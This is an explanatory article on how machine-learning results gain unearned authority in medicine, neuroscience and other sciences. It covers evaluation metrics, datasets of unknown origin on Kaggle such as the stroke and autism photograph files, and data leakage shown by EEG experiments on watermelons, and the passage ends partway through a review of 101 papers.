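# How machine-learning results gain unearned authority in other sciences

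## What it means to use machine learning as scientific evidence

In machine learning, a computer program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a person has written. Computer scientists and statisticians developed these methods, and researchers in most other sciences now use them. A gynaecologist may want to know before an operation whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, or a political scientist whether anyone could have foreseen a civil war. Either can gather past cases with known outcomes, fit a model to some of them, and report how well it predicts the rest as evidence for a claim about tumours or wars.

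Many such claims are sound, but others in medicine, neuroscience, biology and political science have been trusted more than their data and tests justified. Problems can arise at any stage from collecting the data to interpreting the published score, and they are hard to see without some knowledge of how a model's score is produced.

### Training and testing a classifier

Much of this work uses a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category such as ill or healthy. Training starts from a dataset in which every case has a set of measurements and a label, the category somebody assigned to it. Typically, the program predicts a label for each case, compares the predictions with the actual labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to bring the next predictions closer. After many rounds, the result is a formula that takes the measurements of a new case and returns a number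 between 0 and 1, which researchers usually read as a probability. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so a model trained on wrong labels learns to reproduce them.

A flexible model can score almost perfectly on its training cases by memorising their peculiarities, so researchers usually hold some cases back as a test set and score the model only on those. *Use and Misuse of Machine Learning in Anthropology* (2022) reports that Nash and Prewitt instead trained their models on the whole dataset and then tried them on five new cases, far too few to measure accuracy reliably. Another team trained 18 combined models that each reached about 95% accuracy, then hand-picked the best four and had them vote, which raised the accuracy to 100%. Choosing models by their test scores biases those scores upward, so the chosen models must be scored again on cases that were not used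 for training or selection.

When cases are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. In the five-part version, they divide the data into fifths, train the model on four, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each fifth has been the test set once. They then report the average of the five scores. This makes good use of a small dataset, but every case still comes from the same source. The average therefore estimates how well the model would do on more cases of the same kind, but doesn't show how it would do in another hospital or ten years later.

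External validation means testing a finished model on data collected separately from the data used to build it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women awaiting surgery. Its developers used data from 5,909 women who entered their study between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested the model on 894 women who joined between 2015 and 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

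### What the scores measure

To turn a probability into a decision, the researcher sets a threshold and treats everyone above it as positive. The researcher then counts four groups: ill people the model flags, ill people it misses, healthy people it clears, and healthy people it flags by mistake. Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. A patient with a positive result usually cares instead about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are ill.

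Accuracy is the most familiar of these and the easiest to misread. If 1% of a population is ill, a rule that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate but identifies none of the people who are ill. A score therefore means little without a baseline, a simpler or established method to compare the new model with. Calling everybody healthy is the crudest baseline. A more demanding one is logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that calculates a probability from a weighted sum of the measurements.

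Many papers report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. In the external test, ADNEX reached 0.91. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours form 199,640 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, and the model ranked roughly 182,000 of them correctly.

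The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it can stay high even when the probabilities are useless. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery. Calibration, or how well the probabilities match the frequencies doctors later observe, therefore needs a separate check. No particular AUC makes a model useful either, because usefulness depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one that correctly treats a malignant tumour, and doctors and patients have to judge on medical grounds whether that is acceptable.

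### The same test in two populations

Suppose researchers give 10,000 people a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The probability that a person who tests positive is ill depends on the prevalence, which is the proportion of the people tested who are ill.

| | Half are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 5,000 | 100 |
| True cases found | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
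| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive calls that are right | 90% | about 8% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has so many healthy people that the tenth who falsely test positive outnumber the ill by almost ten to one. In general, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity). Here that is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

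People find this hard, including those whose work depends on it. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong. When answers were weighted by confidence, wrong answers outweighed right ones in both groups, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The sample was small, and the questions used percentages, which earlier work had shown to be harder than plain counts. Still, even the problem with the fewest errors had 65% wrong answers, and guessing blindly among its four options would have produced 75%.

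Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, so the test in the table would be typical of these models. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, so about 0.1% of positive predictions from a model with a ratio of 10 would be correct. Among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 16% harm themselves again within a year, so the same ratio would make 66% of positive predictions correct.

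Seventeen of the 53 studies used a case-control design, in which researchers assemble a group of cases and a comparison group, often of similar size, and so choose the prevalence in the dataset. One of these studies covered 600 children in emergency departments, of whom 47% were cases, and 90% of its model's positive predictions were correct. Another study, which did not use this design, followed about 170,000 patients of an eight-hospital system, of whom 0.1% harmed themselves, and fewer than 2% of its model's positive predictions were correct. Yet the second model was better by likelihood ratio, 13.7 against 10.4, so comparing only the percentages of correct positive predictions would rank the two models in the wrong order. Spittal and colleagues judged the algorithms no better than the paper risk scales that doctors have used for decades and that many clinical guidelines already advise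 against.

### Research on methods and research with methods

A model's score can be used to judge a method or to support a claim about the world. Machine-learning researchers usually test whether a method works by comparing it with others on a benchmark, a dataset shared across the field. In machine-learning-based science, researchers use a method to study something else, such as disease, war or the brain. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define this as making a scientific claim with a model's performance as the evidence.

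A flaw in the data can matter more when machine learning is used as evidence for a scientific claim than when it is used to compare methods. If a new image classifier beats an old one on a benchmark full of odd pictures, the comparison may still hold, because both methods faced the same pictures. If a team reports that a classifier can tell patients from healthy people by their brain scans, and concludes that the illness leaves a mark on the brain, that conclusion depends on whose scans they are, who made the diagnoses, and which patients it is meant to cover. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on, notes that an earlier checklist for methods research had no question about the population behind a claim. That question is central to a scientific claim. One of the examples in *REFORMS* is the Fragile Families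 Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. The prediction score was itself the finding, because the aim was to learn how predictable such lives are.

A social media company that predicts which advertisements people will click learns within moments whether it was right, and it does not need the result to hold outside the company. Some scientific predictions can also be checked directly, as when a model proposes a new material and a laboratory tries to make it, but these checks can go wrong. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two December 2023 papers in *Nature* that reported finding over 2.2 million new materials with AI and making 41 of them with robots. Critics soon showed that most of the 41 were misidentified and that the others were already known. There is no comparable test for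 a claim that an illness marks the brain or that wars follow a pattern, so readers mostly have to rely on the model's reported score.

Estimates of how much of science now works this way depend on what is counted. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of about 227 million works, separating those that use AI as a research method from those that only discuss it. Among works from 2024 that reported any method, the share using AI was 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. In neuroscience it was 10%. These figures are probably too low, because abstracts leave methods out. In about 348,000 *PLOS ONE* articles, the share was 7.6% based on full texts but 2.1% based on abstracts. The *AI Index Report 2026*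 (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts AI-related papers at 5.8% to 8.8% of 2025 output across the natural sciences, up from under 1% in 2010, but it also counts papers that only mention AI.

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, found 4.9 million machine-learning publications between 1990 and 2025. They include linear and logistic regression, which Castro-Torres and colleagues leave out, and logistic regression is the most frequent technique in their count. Since about 2015, deep learning, which uses many-layered networks whose workings are hard to interpret, has grown faster than the literature as a whole in every domain, while the older regressions have kept pace or fallen behind. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that researchers in health and social science increasingly accept a result because the model predicts well, where they once asked for an explanation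 they could follow. That conclusion is an interpretation, because counts of terms in titles and abstracts cannot show what convinced a reader. But when nobody can follow a model's reasoning, the argument for its result has to rely more on the test score.

### When a score supports a claim

For a score to carry that weight, five things have to hold together.

- The data are real. The patients or events existed, and someone can trace who recorded them, when and how.
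- The labels are valid. If "depressed" in a dataset means that a person ticked a box in an online survey, a perfect model has predicted box-ticking.
- The test is clean. No information reached the model that it would lack in real use, an error called data leakage.
- The comparison is fair. A competent version of the baseline faced the same cases.
- The inference is justified. The test cases resemble the population in the claim, and the model did not succeed through a shortcut, such as a hospital's mark on the scans of its sickest patients.

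Kapoor and colleagues cover much the same material in 32 questions. Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. An AUC of 0.95 on invented patients is not evidence about real patients, however carefully the researchers split the data into training and test sets. More data of the same kind does not help either, because a larger test set narrows the margin of error around a score but does not correct wrong labels.

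Many of these faults raise scores, but researchers tend to look for faults when scores are low. AI Snake Oil describes how developers assume a mistake and keep adjusting when a model does badly, but believe the result when it does well. The book draws this from two people's experience and does not measure it. Even without bad faith, checking for errors only after disappointing results lets errors that inflate scores reach print.

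A result has unearned authority when the method's reputation or the look of its numbers leads readers to believe it more than its data and tests support. Machine learning's reputation has real achievements behind it, such as AlphaFold, which solved protein structure prediction and whose makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But that success rested on particular data and tests, so it is not evidence that a different model can predict suicide from hospital records. People also tend to credit machines with a great deal of authority and trustworthiness, as Scientific American reported in an article on the use of AI in research, and this may add to the effect.

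Fraud differs from unearned authority because it depends on what the author knew. An invented dataset and an honest mistake can both lead to unearned authority if readers believe the result. On the project page for Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they do not take such mistakes as signs of carelessness, and Narayanan reports several in his own work. They add that a failed result may still be true, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looked. A true claim can therefore have unearned authority. An honest error has no authority if nobody believes it, as when no one cites, teaches or builds on a paper with a botched test set.

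Belief is hard to measure directly. The closest evidence in the adoption data comes from Castro-Torres and colleagues, who found that works using AI methods attract more citations than other works and that, in most fields outside computer science and parts of engineering, journals also retract them at a higher rate. Retractions may partly reflect closer scrutiny, and people cite papers for reasons other than trust. Still, one would expect this pattern if readers credited the work before anyone had checked it.

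## Datasets of unknown or false origin

A claim about patients needs data from real patients, but a researcher can download a medical dataset without learning whether the people in it exist. Many datasets like this are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share datasets and compete to build models. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, came across them while looking for data for his thesis. He tried to trace their origin but found no information about it.

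*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) identified 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models on two of the datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes.

### Two files and 125 studies

The team checked both files against nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for clinical prediction models. The items cover who the patients were, and when, where, why and how their data were collected. A reader can judge from the place and dates which population a model might suit, and from the method whether "stroke" means a finding on a brain scan or something a patient remembered. Both files scored 0 out of 9, according to the researchers' university (QUT, 2026).

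*Stroke Data*, a teaching page that reproduces the stroke file's description, gives the file's origin as "Confidential Source" and limits it to educational use. Each row describes a patient, with columns that include age, blood glucose, marital status, type of work and whether the patient had a stroke. The file has no dates, so nobody can tell whether a doctor measured the glucose before the stroke, as would be necessary to help predict it, or afterwards in hospital.

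The files also contain thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, according to *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, an article on Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers. Real hospital data usually have many gaps, because patients miss appointments and doctors order only the tests they think necessary. Neither the duplicates nor the scarcity of gaps proves that somebody invented the data. An export error can duplicate real patients, and an uploader may have deleted incomplete rows. The stroke file does have some gaps. *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints* (2026), which tested a sampling method on a Kaggle stroke file of 5,110 records, dropped 201 that lacked a body mass index. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify either file's authenticity,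 and that this is reason enough to keep both out of research and care.

Several of the papers gave their own account of where the stroke data came from. Two named clinics in Bangladesh, one named health organisations including the WHO, one named clinical volunteers, and one named electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey. These accounts contradict each other, so most of them must be false. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying". Some may instead have repeated an origin they had read elsewhere, which would be careless but not dishonest. One paper admitted that the data had no known origin and still made clinical recommendations.

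The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one model. Researchers had turned another eleven into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when the study came out. One article stated that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, and another stated that its model was being deployed in a local heart clinic. Both statements come from the researchers themselves, and they don't show how many patients the models affected. Gibson and colleagues found no policy document that cited any of the studies.

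At least 86 review articles have cited the models. Doctors tend to give a review more weight than a single study, because it gathers the evidence on a question in one place. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, includes ten articles that used data from Kaggle, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. Barnett describes a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review check the underlying data.

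### Why the test scores gave no warning

Any of these models could still have scored well, because a fault in a file's origin affects both the training cases and the test set when both come from that file.

Suppose somebody writes a program that invents 5,000 patients. It labels everyone over 60 with high blood glucose as having had a stroke, then flips 5% of all the labels at random to make the data look less tidy. A good classifier will recover the rule and score about 95% on held-out cases, and cross-validation will give about the same figure. The score correctly estimates the model's accuracy on more data from the same program, but it contains no information about real strokes.

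Where the people are real but the labels are doubtful, simple arithmetic shows how little the score settles. Call *a* the share of test cases in which the model agrees with the label, and *c* the share of labels that are correct. With two categories, the model is right about a person in two situations: it agrees with a correct label, or it disagrees with a wrong one. The share of people it gets right must then lie between |*a* + *c* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *c*|. For a model with a published accuracy of 90%, this gives:

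| Labels that are correct | People the model gets right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% to 100% |
| 70% | 60% to 80% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% |

A test measures only *a*. To find out *c*, a reader has to know who made the diagnoses and how, and a file without provenance doesn't record that.

In one recent case, the blood-type labels in the data have no apparent source. Since 2023, more than a dozen papers have reported models that predict a person's blood type from a fingerprint, some with accuracy above 90%, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI靠指紋測血型研究爆疑雲 逾10篇論文原始資料竟無血型紀錄*, 2026). The papers used several collections on Kaggle. Researchers in Australia say the images in all of them appear to come from one older collection, as Retraction Watch reported in *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). Shehu, Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues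 (2018) had assembled that collection of 6,000 prints from 600 people, with labels for gender, hand and finger but none for blood type.

If someone had assigned blood types to these fingers at random, a model tested on new fingers should do no better than one that always guesses the most common blood type. An accuracy above 90% suggests that something in the images correlated with the labels. The original collection includes artificially altered versions of the prints, so the model may have scored well because versions of the same finger were in both the training and test data. Whatever the cause, the high accuracy made an impossible result look like a discovery. Lars Kooijman, one of the Australian researchers, has called for the papers' retraction, and two publishers were investigating by late November 2026.

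External validation could expose such a fault, but only if the second dataset is independent, which is hard to know once files have been copied and renamed. The *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset*, on the repository Mendeley Data, offers 22,419 "patient records". Its column descriptions match those of the Kaggle stroke file, including an employment category misspelt as "Govt_jov". The two files are almost certainly related, but a researcher who missed the misspelling could test a model trained on the Kaggle file on the larger one and report that it also worked in a new population.

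Cleaning can further hide where data came from. Another Mendeley entry, *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, merges Kaggle files on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular disease, with duplicates removed, missing values filled in with estimates and columns given uniform names. These steps are ordinary, but they also erase duplicates and inconsistencies that might have made a later user suspicious.

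### Photographs without diagnoses

Problems with a set of photographs are often visible to anyone who opens the folder. After the preprint, Gibson searched Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke", and one of the first results was a December 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*. The article described a model trained to detect strokes from faces in real time, so that doctors could intervene quickly. One of its two image sets was in a Kaggle folder called "droopy", which the uploader described as 1,024 images of different patients, for educational purposes. Barnett scrolled through the folder and found Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, often with the same picture repeated.

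A reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture appears online, showed that many of the remaining photographs were of people with Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that makes one side of the face droop, as a stroke can. This mistake matters more than the inclusion of celebrities, because a doctor who sees a drooping face needs to know whether the cause is a stroke, which is an emergency, or something less dangerous. A model trained on photographs of Bell's palsy labeled "stroke" learns to treat the two as the same, and if the test photographs are mislabeled in the same way, this raises its score.

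Retraction Watch asked the publisher, Springer Nature, about the article in May 2026, and the journal added a warning to it, then retracted it on 29 June. The retraction notice said the data could no longer be verified at their source, the faces were identifiable with no sign of ethical oversight, and it was unclear whether anyone had confirmed the diagnoses.

Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* recounts how the dataset was taken down over copyright. Barnett had already told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but nothing happened. He then matched four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*, whose policy forbids reuse without written permission. Several appeared to show a girl who had agreed to appear only in that paper. Barnett alerted the journal, the journal complained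 to Kaggle, and the dataset was gone by July.

Kaggle's rules explain the difference, because they protect intellectual property but don't require a medical dataset to show what its description promises. A copyright complaint also comes from an owner who can prove a specific wrong, and a website that ignores it risks a lawsuit. Nobody owns the claim that a face shows a stroke, so no owner can complain if it is false. The dataset's page now returns an error without giving a reason, so researchers who had already downloaded the pictures would not learn from it that they were useless. At least two papers published in 2026 used the pictures.

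The case of the autism photographs lasted longer. In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded pictures of children from websites about autism and put together a set of more than 2,900 faces, half of them labelled "autistic". He uploaded it to Kaggle, and researchers used it to train neural networks to tell the two groups apart. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter (*Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*) that nobody can confirm any child's diagnosis without knowing who the child is. In the table above, this means *c* is unknown for every photograph. The pictures also vary in angle, lighting and expression, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to find.

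The faces of children with and without autism may differ. A fetus's face and brain develop at about the same time, and Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, considers the link between facial features and autism a valid subject of study. Studying it would require a large, controlled set of photographs of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis, used with their families' consent. The Kaggle models provide no evidence for or against a difference.

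A Kaggle user raised concerns about the dataset in a comment, and Piosenka replied that the images were public and that early detection would help children. In May 2022, Piosenka noted that Kaggle had removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service. After the removal, he put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted what appear to be copies on Kaggle. In 2023, the publisher Wiley retracted two papers that used the photographs, but as part of an unrelated investigation. It did not learn of the concerns about the dataset until around the end of 2025.

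Springer Nature noticed the dataset in November 2025, when separate investigations of two papers led to the same pictures. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, had reported one of the papers for its garbled phrases. The publisher then searched its whole catalogue for the dataset and decided to retract 38 papers, proceedings and book chapters and to withdraw the text of all but one. By early December it had retracted five. The Transmitter counted at least 90 publications that cited some version of the photographs, 25 of them in journals of the engineering society IEEE, which said it was investigating. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) reports that *JMIR Formative Research*, a journal from another publisher, attached an expression of concern to a paper in January 2026.

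By 10 July 2026, QUT had counted seven retractions of papers using the stroke and diabetes files. This is only loosely comparable with Springer Nature's 38, because other publishers published most of the stroke and diabetes papers. But the use of children's photographs without their families' consent gave editors a reason to act that did not depend on a scientific argument, as copyright did for Kaggle. The stroke table shows no faces, but consent and copyright are not the only grounds for retraction. *Scientific Reports* has retracted papers solely because nobody could confirm where their data came from.

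### The argument from popularity

Authors who face such objections sometimes answer that the data are widely used. Gibson and Barnett posted their concerns about one stroke paper on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. Its corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, replied that the dataset was "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation" and listed 25 other articles that had used it. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because the authors could not show where the data came from or whether the data were accurate.

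This answer has some merit in research on methods, because a newcomer who uses a familiar file can compare results with those of earlier teams. Wide use could also be evidence of quality if each user had examined the source independently, because somebody would probably have noticed a problem. But the stroke papers gave conflicting accounts of what the source was. Graham Walker, a co-founder of the clinical calculator company MDCalc, said of the failure, "Each layer assumed the previous one had done the work."

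Twenty-five papers that use the same dataset do not provide 25 independent confirmations of a medical finding. If the dataset is false, all 25 results are invalid, however closely their scores agree. A recent review of AI for chronic kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, records separately whether studies used independent groups of patients or reused the same data, so that repeated tests on one dataset are not mistaken for replication.

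In early July 2026 another team posted a preprint on stroke prediction that used the same Kaggle file. The team justified its choice by calling the file "widely adopted" and said that more than 100 research articles had used it. They took that figure from Barnett and his colleagues, who had counted the papers to show how far an unreliable dataset had spread and wanted journals to attach an expression of concern to each one.

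### Who checks where data come from

Kaggle says it relies on its users to describe their data. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic (program-generated) data are entirely legitimate on the site, and that its datasets are intended for use in benchmarking and development, "not as primary evidence for medical research". The stroke and diabetes files broke none of the site's rules. When Gibson reported the misuse, a representative said that Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data and that it was unclear what response he wanted.

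Part of this is fair. The stroke file's description restricts it to education, and researchers who built clinical models on it ignored that. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped to write the guidelines on data provenance, agrees that a repository cannot control how people use what they download, though he thinks repositories should improve their documentation. But users can only treat real and synthetic data differently if somebody has said which is which, and the stroke file cites a "Confidential Source", which suggests that a source exists. Kaggle also gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, which Barnett thinks encourages them to post more.

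*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses such a dataset more carefully. Its 1,000 records came from a public repository, and it could not be established whether the measurements came from real patients, a program or a mixture of the two. The paper states this and uses the dataset only to compare methods, which removes most of the problem.

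A researcher can quickly count duplicates and gaps, look at the pictures and run a few of them through a reverse image search. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of Gait Mat and Multisensor Biomechanical Features*, an audit of a public dataset for detecting knee osteoarthritis, found an identical recording from a pressure-sensing insole filed under opposite classes. No model that relies on that recording can get both cases right. These checks can find contradictions within a file, but they cannot show that a tidy file describes real people, because a competent forger would leave no duplicates and add a plausible number of gaps.

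Establishing where a dataset came from requires someone to vouch for it. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada employs full-time staff to validate new data before adding them to its database. The overview *Towards equitable AI for women's health* leaves out any source of unknown provenance. Where the same heart disease data appear both on Kaggle and in the older UCI repository, it lists only the UCI version, which is better documented. Felix Ritchie, who developed a widely used framework for safe access to data, wants a register of validated datasets and wants journals to reject papers that use any others. Dominy sketches how this might work, with outside certification and blockchain technology to protect the stored files. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered a file since its registration, but not that the data were genuine to begin with. The certifiers would have to check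 that. A strict register could also exclude useful open collections. Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity, points to DermAtlas, an open database of skin conditions that helps doctors diagnose very rare cases.

A known owner can also notice when somebody misdescribes sound data. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes how Wolsink found two papers and a preprint that had used her open dataset to detect deception from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, although her team had measured only skin conductance and breathing. She had no experience of machine learning, but she could spot the error because she knew what her team had recorded. She wrote to the journal, and within three days its editorial board had decided to retract both papers, far sooner than she had expected. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) reports that a small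 neuroscience journal asked Bishop to review a paper in August 2026, and she could tell from the abstract that it used brain scans she had published four years earlier. Nobody can check the stroke file this way, because it is not known who collected the data or whether anyone did.

Nobody yet knows how common such files are. Gibson and his colleagues chose the stroke and diabetes datasets because they were popular and had no clear origin, so little can be inferred from them about the rest of Kaggle's more than 550,000 datasets. The team is now measuring how many prediction models use data of unknown provenance. To find out whether the problem is enormous or they were "just unlucky", as Barnett put it, the researchers also plan to audit 100 Kaggle datasets for quality and fitness for medical research.

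## Test data that leak into training

A model's score can be far too high, even on a dataset that describes real people and has correct labels, if information about the test cases reaches the model during training. This data leakage often happens through a line of code that looks like routine preparation, and readers cannot detect it from the score alone.

### The watermelon experiment

Leakage is easiest to see when the labels are unrelated to the data. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) examined research on recognising people's emotions from EEG. As a control, they put a cap with 64 EEG sensors on a watermelon, recorded it for more than an hour and took 40 one-minute segments from the recording. They randomly labelled each segment 0 or 1, so a test without leakage should give about 50% accuracy.

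They then cut the recordings into shorter segments, as many EEG researchers do to get more training cases, shuffled the segments and ran cross-validation on them. Accuracy rose well above chance, and rose further as the segments got shorter.

An EEG signal drifts slowly, so two one-second segments from the same minute look more alike than two from different minutes. Cutting 40 one-minute recordings into one-second segments turns 40 cases into 2,400, and each segment keeps the label of its recording. In ten-fold cross-validation, the program trains on nine tenths of the shuffled segments, so for each test segment, about 53 of the 59 others from the same recording are in the training data. Khan and colleagues used five folds, which puts about 47 there.

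The classifier was k-nearest neighbours, which here finds the five training segments most similar to a new one and takes a majority vote of their labels. The most similar segments are usually siblings, meaning segments from the same recording, and siblings always have the right label, so the classifier only has to recognise which recording a segment came from. Even six segments per recording are enough, because each segment then has five siblings, about four of them are in the training data, and three votes decide the result.

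The same thing happens with people. DEAP is a widely used public dataset in which 32 volunteers watched 40 one-minute music videos while wearing EEG sensors, then rated how each video made them feel. Khan and colleagues tried to predict whether a person had rated a video as pleasant or unpleasant. Accuracy was about 53% without segmentation, over 90% with six segments per recording, and nearly 100% with sixty. When they kept all the segments of a recording together in either the training set or the test set, accuracy stayed at about 52% however many segments they used.

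The rise from 52% to nearly 100% came entirely from the way the data were split. The 52% came from one simple classifier that used the strength of the signal in five frequency bands, so EEG may still contain traces of emotion that a better method could detect.

An earlier experiment with ten watermelons measured the two steps separately. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, describe the classifier's route to the label with a formula that, for a fixed set of recordings, comes to this:

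P(label | segment) = Σ P(label | recording) × P(recording | segment), summed over all recordings

Both factors on the right can be estimated without any brain activity. The first comes from looking up a recording's label, and the second is the chance that a segment came from that recording, which the drift reveals. With watermelon data arranged like DEAP, a small neural network identified the right recording 97% of the time, against 2.5% by chance, and the right label 89% of the time, against 25% by chance among the four labels. When Xu and colleagues held out whole recordings, label accuracy fell to 25%. They repeated the test on EEG from people who had been listening to speech, labelling it as if they had been watching the videos. The network scored 74% with shuffled segments and 25% with whole recordings held out.

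This bears on a long dispute about reading images from the brain. In 2017 a team reported that a network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of picture a person was looking at, with 82.9% accuracy. Each person had seen all 50 pictures of one kind in a row, so the network could have told the kinds apart by how the EEG drifted over time. Another team repeated the experiment with the pictures in random order, and accuracy fell to chance. Defenders of the original design replied that a random order may tire people and weaken the brain's response. They also argued that if drift were responsible, EEG from the rest periods next to a block should be classified as belonging to that block, and they found that it was not.

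The effects of the picture and the drift are hard to separate in human data, because the two change together. Xu and colleagues used recordings from a watermelon, which sees no pictures, and still got 89% across the 40 kinds. Drift alone can therefore produce a score as high as the original one, but this doesn't show how much of the original score came from drift. Filtering out slow changes doesn't solve the problem, because they got high accuracy from every frequency band. They also stress that many EEG studies don't depend on drift.

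The problem persists in current work. *CoupleFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting which of two voices a listener is attending to, compares two possible leaks. The test recordings may be new but use stories the listener already heard in the training recordings, or segments of the same recording may appear in both training and test data. Only the shared recordings inflated accuracy, and the team had split its data that way for its earlier decoders.

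Brain scans have the same problem in space rather than time, because each scan consists of many image slices, and slices from one person can end up in both the training and test data. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites a test in which a model reached 94% accuracy when researchers shuffled the slices and 66% when they kept each person's slices together. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's conditions for a credible result.

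### Choosing features and settings

Leakage can happen when a researcher uses the test cases to make a decision about the model, even if none of those cases is in the training data.

Test data can leak into training when a researcher chooses which measurements, or features, to give a model. Suppose 40 recordings are randomly labeled as belonging to one of two groups, and each has 256 features, one for every combination of 64 sensors and four frequency bands. If the researcher compares each feature's average in the two groups with a t-test, about 13 features will seem to differ by luck at the usual 5% threshold. If all 40 recordings were used to pick those 13, the differences will tend to appear in the recordings set aside for testing too, because those recordings helped determine which features were picked. The researcher can avoid this by picking features using only the training recordings.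 Some features will still look good by luck, but that luck will not carry over to the test.

Researchers also have to choose the classifier's settings, such as how many neighbours it uses. Khan and colleagues trained on 70% of the recordings and tested on the remaining 12. A classifier that guesses at random has about a 7% chance of getting at least nine of 12 right. If a researcher tries 20 independent settings, the chance that at least one does this well by luck is about 78%. Real settings resemble one another, so the actual chance is lower, but reporting the best score still presents luck as a finding.

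Khan and colleagues measured both effects, on the watermelon and on DEAP's ratings of pleasantness.

| Decision | Data | Made with test data | Made with training data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features to use | DEAP | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| | Watermelon | 64.0% | 47.0% |
| Which settings to use | DEAP | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| | Watermelon | 77.7% | 50.5% |

Even the DEAP figures obtained without leakage slightly overstate the model's performance, because one rating was more common than the other. When Khan and colleagues gave both ratings equal weight, these figures dropped to about 59%.

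### The review of 101 papers

To find out how common these mistakes are, Khan and colleagues reviewed 101 journal articles from 2017 to 2023 that used the DEAP dataset to recognise emotions from EEG, favouring the most cited papers of each year. They looked for four faults and found at least one in 88 papers (87%).

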